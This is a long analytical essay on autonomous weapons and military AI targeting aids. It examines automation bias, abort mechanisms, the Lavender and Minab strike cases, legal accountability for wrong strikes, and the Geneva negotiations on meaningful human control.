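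Operators also miss things when they have too little to do. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators were missing submarines. To study the problem, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. An operator who has watched empty fields since midnight is in a similar position when the tractor appears at four in the morning. Shorter shifts help but require more operators.

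The effects of too much and too little work can also combine. In the 1993 experiment, constant reliability led people to lose track of the automated monitor when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but not when monitoring was their only task. Giving each operator one weapon, one screen and a short shift would thus be safest for civilians, but it would also save an army the least labour.

### What it takes to stop a strike

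Measure 7D of the December 2025 text allows either timely deactivation or a mechanism such as self-destruction. Only deactivation lets an operator act on his doubts, but a self-destruct timer works even if the radio link has failed.

| Way of stopping the strike | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's abort command | A working link, a reason to doubt the target and enough time | The enemy jams the link, the operator is busy, or impact is too close |
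| A timer that ends the mission | A clock and a reliable mechanism | The weapon misclassifies something before the time is up |
| Automatic abort when the link fails | A receiver that detects the loss | The link works but the operator does nothing |
| A second check by the onboard software | New images that change the classification | The software keeps giving the same label |

An abort command is technically feasible on some small weapons. The American manufacturer AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" function on its Switchblade munition that lets the user call off an attack if civilians appear. That user is watching live video of a target he chose, so he can see the civilians and has a link over which to send the command. The operator of an autonomous weapon may have no link to it, may not be able to see what it is attacking, or may not be paying attention.

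Jamming cuts the link between operator and drone in the places where armies most want autonomy. A designer could make the drone abandon its attack whenever it loses contact. But an enemy with a jammer could then stop every attack, so an army would probably either switch the function off or refuse to buy the drone. The alternative is to design the drone so that it needs a link to start an attack but not to finish one. The operator could then see the scene when the attack starts but, if the link failed after that, would not see a child run into the road.

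Mechanisms also fail more often in war than in trials. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian group that clears explosives, found that Israeli M85 bomblets with a self-destruct device had a far higher dud rate in Lebanon in 2006 than the roughly 1% that earlier tests had suggested. Even when an abort works, the weapon has to land somewhere, so an operator who diverts a munition from a tractor has to know that the next field is empty.

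*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) cites a definition of meaningful human control as the capacity to make informed choices in adequate time. The Geneva texts express the time requirement as "in a timely manner", without specifying a length of time. A state could meet it on paper by giving the operator a stop button that works for 25 seconds, even if he needs 30.

Operators may also be reluctant to abort a strike because of how people assign blame. Kahn and colleagues point to research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. When a weapon strikes unless someone stops it, letting it strike is the inaction. An operator who wrongly aborts an attack on a real tank has visibly done something, and the tank may kill his comrades, whereas if he lets a wrong strike proceed, he has done nothing, and perhaps nobody will find out. Nobody appears to have tested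 this with weapons operators, but it would make an operator who is in doubt more likely to let the strike on the farmer proceed.

### Lavender

The closest operational cases are decision-support systems such as Lavender in Gaza and Maven in Iran. They provide evidence about what people do with a machine's proposals in war, but they are not autonomous weapons, because people approved the strikes and chose the munitions.

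In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on software called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one point marked as many as 37,000. They said the army approved wide use after a check of several hundred names found it about 90% accurate. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

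The claimed 10% error is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, not the false-positive rate used in the earlier calculations. If the list held 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. If the software had examined all of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million inhabitants, its false-positive rate would be less than 0.2%. That would be an excellent result by most technical standards, but it would still have put thousands of people on a target list by mistake.

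The 20-second check would have caught few of these mistakes. An officer could use it to remove a woman from the list, and perhaps to catch a case where a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not to tell a fighter from a male teacher or policeman. Even if the officer in that account had deeply distrusted the software, he might still have approved almost every wrong name, because the procedure gave him no time to use any other evidence.

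The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote to their study that the reports of approval within seconds are likely incorrect. They attribute the outcomes to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

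*Israel's AI-Driven High-Tech Genocide*, an article in the strongly partisan newsletter Savage Minds, quotes a later UN Special Committee report that described soldiers as "reportedly authorizing strikes in a matter of seconds". The committee drew on +972 Magazine and The Guardian, so its report adds little independent evidence. No public inquiry has examined the system's records, and the 10% and 20-second figures remain claims by anonymous officers, which the army disputes.

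If Kahn and colleagues are right, automation bias is the wrong name for what happened. Commanders decided to tolerate one wrong name in ten, and an officer who follows that rule is not overestimating the machine. A course on automation bias for junior analysts would not change the commanders' decision.

### The strikes on Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

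Responsibility for the strike is fairly clear. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess. In September, a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd. The two strikes together killed at least 178 civilians. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. The mission also accused American forces of acting recklessly, according to the Reuters report in Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

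"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires, and the mission's report is not binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it, and US Central Command, which ran the campaign, denied responsibility for Lamerd. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings of their department's own investigation until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Those findings do not appear to have become public by 4 December.

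Most of what is known about AI's role comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and proposed which unit should strike a target and how. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described these functions publicly. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier press reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

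The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that no public evidence shows that software decided to attack the school. The error was in a military database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An American analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. Minab differs from the tractor case because the strike could happen without an image classifier making a mistake. For the same reason, the Pentagon's old test figures for Maven explain little about the strike. Air Force Times cites data published in 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts.

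The staff's reported behaviour closely fits the definition of an error of omission. According to officials interviewed by Bloomberg, some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It flagged nothing about the school, and they apparently took this to mean the record was sound. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that Maven did not perform. Zee News reports that Palantir has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies.

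Satellite images offered better evidence. They show separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It is less certain whether this evidence reached the people who approved the strike. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the other reports, because an image from 2019 should have shown the play area. Either the images were older and the approving officers lacked the evidence, or the images showed signs of a school that nobody recognised and the officers failed to use the evidence they had.

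Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, as quoted in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Both claims can be true, but the speed makes the human decision less valuable as a safeguard. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven helped staff cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. The Pentagon had cut staff from the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the Minab site.

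A proper review would have been feasible. Taking a fresh look at 1,000 sites for an hour each requires 1,000 working hours, or 25 people for a 40-hour week. The review could have been done before the battle, because a fixed building can be checked weeks in advance. Physics gives a loitering munition's operator only seconds, but in the Minab case people had little time because of the schedule they had set.

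Others reject the emphasis on AI. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who attributed the error to people, and Lawfare published an argument that the problem was how the Pentagon worked, not the presence of AI. Bloomberg's later account, which draws on more than two dozen current and former officials, includes AI among the causes, alongside old intelligence, haste and staff cuts. These explanations are compatible. Software did not choose a school over a barracks, but people who expected it to check their data may have checked less themselves. How much this contributed to the deaths is unknown, and the unpublished report may not settle it.

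### Whether training, guidance and displays help

The Geneva drafts rely on training, guidance for personnel and understandable interfaces to counter automation bias. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, also calls for training so that users understand a system's limits.

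Some evidence suggests that training helps. Besides the West Point comparison, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt tested training in a simulated flight task in 2000. Participants who had learned about automation bias made fewer errors of commission but just as many errors of omission. Crews of two made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, so a second operator is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If the reports about Minab are right, its staff did not make the kind of error that this training reduced.

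Requiring only that operators be aware of automation bias is a low standard. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires providers of high-risk AI to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the bias also has organisational, motivational and contextual causes, which the provider does not control. They add that it is hard to prove that bias influenced a decision, because often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. An army controls more of the causes of bias than a software company does, because it sets the shifts, the number of weapons per operator and the pace of the campaign. The Geneva measures on bias mention none of these causes.

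Guidance could do more if it prescribed the order in which operators work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Their own experiment included a step of this kind, because participants had to answer before seeing the advice. A display could likewise show the operator the picture for five seconds and prompt him to say what he sees before it reveals the label. This takes time, so it suits a munition that circles for an hour much better than a battery defending a port. It would also help with errors of omission, because the operator would have to look whether or not the system had raised an alarm.

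Armies could also copy a method from airports, which insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff inspect. This keeps the staff searching and records how many they miss. An army could insert pictures of tractors labelled "tank" into its operators' practice sessions, as rarely as it expects such errors in the field. It would then know what share of errors its operators catch when errors are rare, and could refuse to rely on their veto if the share was small. Without this measurement, a state can report that it trained its operators, but nobody can tell how many civilians the training protects.

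In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A soldier has the same incentive only if he expects somebody to examine a strike that his screen recorded as a destroyed tank.

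## Who answers for a wrong strike that nobody could see

Holding people to account for a wrong strike is supposed to protect civilians from later ones. A commander who expects to answer for deaths has a reason to check a road before he sends a weapon over it, and an army that investigates a mistake can correct its cause. Fear of blame does little to prevent an error nobody suspects, because it affects only risks that people can foresee. An investigation can uncover such an error, but only after the error has killed someone and somebody has realised that there is something to investigate.

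The two aims can also conflict, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. Civil aviation therefore separates accident investigations, whose only purpose is to prevent further accidents, from proceedings about blame.

Suppose an army has tested an autonomous weapon on 600 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. Its lawyers have approved the weapon, and a commander sends it to search a supply road for military lorries for half an hour, within a carefully drawn boundary. It destroys a civilian bus with 30 people aboard. The trials had not included a bus of that make, and the software classified it as a military vehicle. The operator could have aborted the attack but saw only a target symbol.

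### The operator

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime. Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. Under Article 32, a factual mistake rules out guilt if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. The operator thought he was watching an attack on a military vehicle, so he did not intend to attack civilians. A prosecutor might also struggle to show that he directed the attack at all, since he only let it continue.

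Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe an absurd one. Many military codes also punish carelessness, but a careful soldier looking at the same screen would have made the same mistake. The operator would have a weaker defence if he had ignored a clear picture of a bus. An army that buys a display showing only symbols therefore protects its operators from blame, but it also keeps them from seeing when they should stop a strike to save civilians.

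Honest mistakes often go unpunished even when the people who made them had much more to look at. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a team had followed a white car for hours on video. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but the US Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

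### The commander

Article 87 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches by the people under their command. Under Article 86, a superior may face criminal or disciplinary penalties for a subordinate's breach if he knew about it, or had information from which he should have concluded it, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to act.

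These articles concern what subordinates do. A weapon cannot commit a crime, and the operator did not commit one, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. Oddly, Article 28 lets the ICC convict a commander who carelessly failed to notice that his soldiers were murdering civilians, but not one who carelessly failed to notice that his weapon was killing them.

He could still be guilty of a crime of his own if he recklessly chose to use the weapon, meaning he knew of a serious risk to civilians and took it without justification. Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough. The First Additional Protocol treats wilful attacks on civilians as grave breaches. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo, that wilful attacks include reckless ones. ICC judges have read Article 30 more strictly, as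 requiring virtual certainty that the consequence will follow.

The commander in the bus case was not reckless by either standard. After 600 trials without an error, he could be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was below about 0.5% in the conditions tested, and he had no reason to suspect a problem with buses. Someone could blame him for not asking which vehicles the testers had left out, but that failure would be negligence at most.

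Guiding principles published by E-International Relations, a website for scholars, would hold people responsible for the unintended but foreseeable effects of these weapons, including through command responsibility. They also recommend limiting how long a weapon operates autonomously, so that harm does not become reasonably foreseeable, and requiring authorisation from a higher level of command as the risk grows. The principles are sensible military policy because they give senior commanders a reason to ask whether civilians are at risk, but they are too broad as a description of criminal law, since many foreseeable accidents are not war crimes.

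### If earlier errors had reached the commander

Now suppose ground troops had examined 15 vehicles the weapon destroyed on earlier searches, found that three were civilian buses, and told the commander. If the traffic has not changed and the errors are independent, each further strike has a 20% chance of hitting a bus. The chance that at least one of the next ten strikes hits one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

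If he launches the weapon again on the same settings, prosecutors would have a strong case against him in a court that accepts recklessness. Convicting him at the ICC would be harder. The weapon will almost certainly destroy another bus over a long campaign, but any single strike is unlikely to do so. Lawyers could argue at length about whether knowing these odds amounts to intentionally directing an attack against civilians.

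The duty of precaution is easier to apply. If he could feasibly have excluded the bus route, sent a second drone to film the road or used another weapon, he probably violated IHL by doing none of these. His superiors could discipline him for that without proving a war crime.

If the operator had read the report, he would know that one symbol in five had been a bus. If he still let every attack proceed without trying to check, he too might be reckless. The commander could then be liable for a subordinate's crime in any court that treats such recklessness as criminal.

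A commander who receives no reports is therefore legally safer than one who receives them. The law on command responsibility deals with this only in part. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held in 2001 that a superior must have had information that put him on notice, and that failing to look for it does not make him liable. An ICC chamber said in 2009 that "should have known" requires commanders to be more active in finding out what their troops are doing. But both rulings concerned crimes by soldiers rather than wrong strikes by autonomous weapons.

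An army can remove the incentive by sending every confirmed misclassification to every commander who uses the same software and recording who received it. Nobody did this for the Patriot crews of 2003, although tests had shown that their system misclassified aircraft.

### The developer

The engineers who trained the network may have finished their work in peacetime, years before anyone chose this road. Under the Rome Statute, an accomplice must assist for the purpose of facilitating a crime. The engineers had no such purpose, and in the bus case there may have been no crime to assist.

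Whether the developers could have foreseen the strike depends on how specifically it is described. They could hardly have predicted that this make of bus, from this angle, would score above the threshold. But anyone building a weapon to search roads knows that it will encounter buses, so leaving them out of the trials was careless. A manager who hid failed trials from the army would be far more to blame, and his deception would also help to excuse the commander.

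Responsibility is also spread over many companies. One firm may supply the camera, another the labelled pictures and a third the network. According to the United Nations transcript, an observer organisation asked delegates on 2 September to consider how states could ensure that technology companies and data suppliers exercise due diligence and assess risks, without creating new obligations for them.

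Suing the manufacturer may not work either. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims. American law bars suits over the armed forces' combatant activities in wartime, and the court extended that protection to the contractors.

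### The state

A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even if no individual soldier is guilty. This rule is in Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol and is also part of customary law. A commander who launches a weapon acts for his state, so the government cannot deny responsibility for the launch by blaming the software for the strike on the bus.

But somebody still has to show that the state broke a rule. Lawyers disagree on whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target violates IHL. If it does not, a state that tested the weapon and limited the attack properly may owe the passengers' families nothing under that law.

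In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. The judges thought that whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. They did not need to establish who had fired it, because Russia was responsible for both its own soldiers and the separatists. They had seen no evidence that anyone had taken steps to identify the target accurately, and found a violation of the right to life. In the bus case the army had taken such steps, so the families' claim would be weaker.

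Governments sometimes pay without accepting liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a more dependable arrangement in *War Torts* (2016). She argued that autonomous weapons can cause what looks like a war crime without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be liable for the resulting harm.

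This kind of liability would suit the bus case better than a search for a culprit. The families would receive compensation, and the government would have a financial reason to correct an error it can't fairly blame anyone for. But most victims have no court where they can sue, because states are generally immune in other countries' courts from suits over their armed forces' conduct.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

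The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that the problem is more fundamental than gaps in particular laws, because a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered three candidates for that responsibility.

- The programmers are not responsible if they told the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. A system that learns and chooses for itself may also do things they could neither predict nor control.
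- The commander ordered the weapon into action but did not determine which targets it would choose, so it would be unfair to blame him for its choice.
- The machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility involves the possibility of punishment and nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. His main example was an AI-controlled aircraft that, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The weapon that destroyed the bus applied fixed settings to an image, much as a mine reacts to a weight, and had no reasons of its own. Critics such as Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), argue that machines like this only carry out decisions that people made earlier, so responsibility stays with those people.

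Sparrow also anticipated the reply that a commander accepts the risk of a weapon's errors when he activates it. A gunner who fires at long range knows that some shells will miss, and he is still responsible if one hits a house he did not aim at. Sparrow found this persuasive for ordinary weapons but thought it unfair to hold the commander responsible once the machine really chooses its own targets. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) tried to remove the unfairness by having a person of sufficiently high rank agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does.

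Such an agreement can settle who must explain the strike to the families, order the inquiry and perhaps resign. These consequences give an officer a reason to ask awkward questions before he signs. But agreeing to answer for an error nobody knew about does not make anyone guilty of it. Few people would think it just to imprison a general because a network confused two vehicles he had never seen.

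Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) reject Sparrow's premise. People drive over bridges that engineers have built to an accepted level of safety, and if one collapses although everyone met the standard, perhaps nobody is to blame. They think a weapon should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly, and that governments should regulate its reliability. This fits the bus case well, except that drivers benefit from the bridge and can vote for the government that regulates it, while the passengers on the bus had no say in the enemy's test standards.

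A more practical version of Sparrow's argument about machines that choose for themselves applies to this weapon, although the original does not. After the Kabul strike, investigators could ask the people who had watched the car why they had misread what they saw, but nobody in the bus case had looked at the bus. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. That claim is too strong for states, which can be responsible without such control, but it is close to the truth for individuals.

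### The accountability clauses in Geneva

Part V of the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS provides that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times for their decisions about these weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It also requires states to take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations, and includes clauses on individual accountability and internal mechanisms for incidents.

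In the debate of 2 September, Turkey's delegate asked for the duty to ensure individual accountability to be reworded as "should ensure" or, failing that, "must uphold". She said that individual responsibility for international crimes is well established, but that its application to attacks in which a system identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention is unsettled. The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, replied that the text included terms such as traceability because of this difficulty, but those terms had been removed two days later.

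Canada objected that "must ensure individual accountability" could oblige a state to guarantee a result, and proposed that states "take measures" instead. The objection is fair in the bus case, because a state can hold an honest inquiry and find that no individual did anything wrong. Norway resisted changing "must" to "should", because the paragraph is meant to prevent an accountability gap as machines take over human tasks. Bangladesh had supported an explicit reference to individual criminal responsibility. Its delegate said that autonomy must never become "a legal shield", but that commanders, programmers and manufacturers should not be automatically liable. Chile also ruled out liability without fault and warned against confusing the chain of command with the rules on individual liability.

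Turkey's statement of 4 September, that the text creates no new duties, also covered these clauses. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate added that accepting the word "must" did not mean acknowledging that the clauses reflect settled customary law. Turkey has not joined the First Additional Protocol, so Articles 86, 87 and 91 bind it only as far as they are also customary law. The families of people killed by a Turkish weapon could not rely on the Geneva clauses to prove that those articles are customary law.

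The same dispute affected the clause on investigations. Pakistan said that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and Ukraine also considered the duty customary, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. The United States said the draft had wrongly turned internal mechanisms from a good practice into an obligation. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph, which it considered an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs. In den Bosch then cut the paragraph to what he called the essence, so that it would not dictate internal matters, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September.

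Even the longer December version might not have led to an inquiry into the bus. It covered incidents that "may involve violations of IHL", and the army's files record the destruction of a military vehicle within the limits the commander set. Someone outside the army has to report that it was a bus. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon at first said that it had hit a terrorist target, and it admitted the error only after The New York Times examined the evidence. An army could instead open an inquiry whenever it receives a credible report of civilian deaths, whatever its own records show.

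### What investigators need

Once an inquiry begins, its findings depend on records that someone decided to keep before the strike.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Where investigators may find it if the munition has exploded |
|---|---|---|
| The last images, with the label and its score | Whether a person could have recognised the bus | Only on the ground, if the munition transmitted them |
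| Software version, target profile and threshold | Whether the weapon would make the same mistake again | The army's or manufacturer's files |
| The commander's limits and his information about traffic | Whether he took proper precautions | Headquarters |
| A timed recording of the operator's screen | Whether he had a reason and enough time to abort | The control station |
| Test results and error reports, with the names of recipients | Who knew about the problem | The army's or manufacturer's files |
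| Wreckage, photographs and witness statements | What the weapon actually hit | The road, if investigators can reach it |

The first two records, the image and the exact software version, are the most useful for preventing a similar strike on another bus, because engineers can usually use them to reproduce the error and test a correction. If the image is lost, they can still photograph a bus of the same make from the same height and run the pictures through the old software version, provided nobody has overwritten it.

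Traceability would have covered much of this technical material. Britain's delegate pointed out that the term generally refers to reconstructing how a system reached its outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Because this is so close to explainability, she suggested that the text mention only explainability. According to Human Rights Watch, the final elements contain neither term.

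Armies may keep logs anyway, because their engineers need them to improve the software. Existing duties to investigate and punish war crimes also remain. But these duties do not specify which data a weapon must save, and a state that records only "target destroyed" would not violate any known provision of the final elements. The missing data could protect a guilty commander by hiding what he knew, and could also leave an innocent operator unable to show that his screen had displayed only a symbol.

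India had reservations about the terms "traceable" and "explainable", but proposed that states trace weapons and keep records throughout the weapons' life cycle to stop them from reaching terrorists. Such records would show who had owned the weapon that hit the bus, but not why the software had classified the bus as a military vehicle.

Outside investigators would have even less to work with. Turkey also put on record that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. States have understandable reasons to keep these secret, since an enemy who knows how a classifier works can learn to deceive it. An army can secure access for its own investigators through its contract with the manufacturer, but a UN fact-finding mission would probably have to rely on the wreckage, the witnesses and the state's own account of how the software had classified the bus.

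## Whether less human control could protect civilians better

Soldiers mistake civilians for enemies too, and some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that machines could do so less often. If they are right, requiring a person to approve every strike could lead to more civilian deaths. The effect on civilians depends partly on what an army would use instead of the autonomous weapon, such as a rifleman, a remotely piloted drone or an artillery barrage.

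### Machines that can afford to wait

A soldier who can't tell whether the man in a doorway is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait, because if the man turns out to be armed, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued this for years, partly with research money from the US Army. His *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* adds that robots feel neither fear nor anger and may come to have better sensors than people. He also thinks they could avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe.

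Most of Arkin's evidence concerns human failings, including a long record of war crimes. He had much less evidence about robots, since his laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation. He expected machines to comply with IHL better than soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily". In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) opposed a ban but supported a moratorium until researchers knew whether the benefit was achievable. He would then allow the weapons only on narrow missions, mainly in wars between states, where they would encounter fewer civilians. Soldiers would stay beside the weapons, and people would be able to override the weapons. In some respects, these conditions are stricter than those in the Geneva drafts.

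Governments have made a broader case. The United States' working paper for the Group of Experts, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon* (2018), lists five ways autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. The last column of the table addresses whether each benefit requires a weapon that chooses its own target.

| Proposed benefit | Example in the paper | Must the weapon choose its own target? |
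|---|---|---|
| Munitions that destroy or disarm themselves | Anti-aircraft shells that burst before they fall back to the ground | No |
| Better awareness of civilians | Software that searches hours of surveillance video | No |
| Better estimates of an attack's effects | Computer models of collateral damage | No |
| Automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement | Missiles that find the intended target after launch; submunitions that search for armoured vehicles | Only in some cases, such as the submunitions |
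| Less need to fire at once in self-defence | Robots that scout ahead of a patrol; guns that shoot down incoming rockets | Not for the scouts, but yes for the guns in automatic mode |

The paper's most famous example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Fewer and more accurate bombs usually mean fewer dead civilians nearby. But people had chosen the bridge, so the example shows the value of precise guidance, which is separate from the ability to recognise a target. If software mislabels a tractor as a tank, precise guidance will not stop the missile from hitting it.

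The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) repeated the five points and suggested that the Group of Experts start by cataloguing examples. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference in September 2026 that it saw "big advantages" in these weapons, which could significantly reduce the negative impact of their use. Russia gave no evidence and used the claim to argue against new restrictions.

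### The human record in Afghanistan

Larry Lewis, who analysed civilian casualties for the American military, provided much better evidence about human error. In a 2018 report for CNA, an American research organisation that works for the Navy, he found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan were caused by misidentification, in which troops attacked civilians they believed to be fighters. Civilians were harmed about as often because they were near a real target, which many people assume is the main cause. Lewis had served on the US delegation to the Geneva talks (CNA, *Larry Lewis*), so he was not a neutral observer, though several of his findings are awkward for the American military.

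One of his cases fits Arkin's argument well. In May 2011, American soldiers at an outpost in Kunar province mistook a group of girls for insurgents, who had attacked the soldiers every day for a week. The girls were on a nearby ridge, cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles. The soldiers saw four figures who seemed to be digging and moving rocks, one of whom seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. None wore a headscarf, because the girls were using theirs to carry the grass. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others, aged between 6 and 17.

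A robot on that ridge could have gone closer to look. But if it had been guarding the outpost, the commander would have had good reason to set it to fire early to protect the soldiers behind it. Those soldiers' fear could then have determined the robot's settings, even though the robot itself would have felt none.

Operators who are safe from enemy fire can still misidentify civilians. In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched three vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours because they thought insurgents were on their way to attack American troops. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and moved away until they were about 12 kilometres from the troops. Imagery analysts told the crew that the group included children, but this information did not reach the soldiers who decided to strike. Helicopters then fired on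 the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties. The drone crew were in no danger, although they may well have feared for the troops on the ground.

American forces also misidentified each other, even though they had radios, markings and a shared command. Lewis reports that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties (17%) in the high-intensity phase of the Iraq war in 2003.

### The Kabul strike

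The team behind the strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had hours of video too. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the team was looking for a white Toyota Corolla that it expected to carry another bomb. It followed the car of Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and thought the water containers he loaded were explosives. The missile killed him and nine members of his family. The inspector general, Sami Said, blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, which is close to Arkin's scenario fulfilment.

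It's less clear that an autonomous weapon would have spared the family. A good image classifier would have correctly identified a white car, a man and some containers, but the video could not show what was in the containers. If the target profile had been a white Corolla stopping at suspicious addresses, the weapon might have attacked the same car without anyone having watched Ahmadi that day.

Software could have helped more in the last two minutes, when the team did not notice in time that a child had appeared on the video. A program that only searched for people could have raised an alarm without any authority to fire.

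### Iran Air Flight 655

Arkin's example is Iran Air Flight 655, which the *Vincennes* shot down on 3 July 1988 with 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew soon labelled it an F-14 fighter, probably because an operator had picked up a military transponder signal. The signal may have come from another aircraft, since the operator had to adjust the equipment's range setting by hand to follow the airliner. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

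The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Rogers received the correct altitude until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then reported that it was descending, and three others believed the same. The investigators could not reconcile these reports with the climb recorded by the Aegis system. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* cites unnamed officials who said that radar on two nearby American frigates had also shown the airliner level or climbing.

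Software that compared successive altitude readings would not have reported a descent, which counts in favour of automation, but the airliner might still have been shot down. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, doubted that the altitude report was decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship, had not answered repeated warnings and could still have attacked from its true height. Crowe was defending his own service and had a motive to play down the crew's mistake, but he listed accurate observations. An automatic system using those criteria might have fired too, as the Patriot crew did when broad criteria led their system to classify a British Tornado as a missile.

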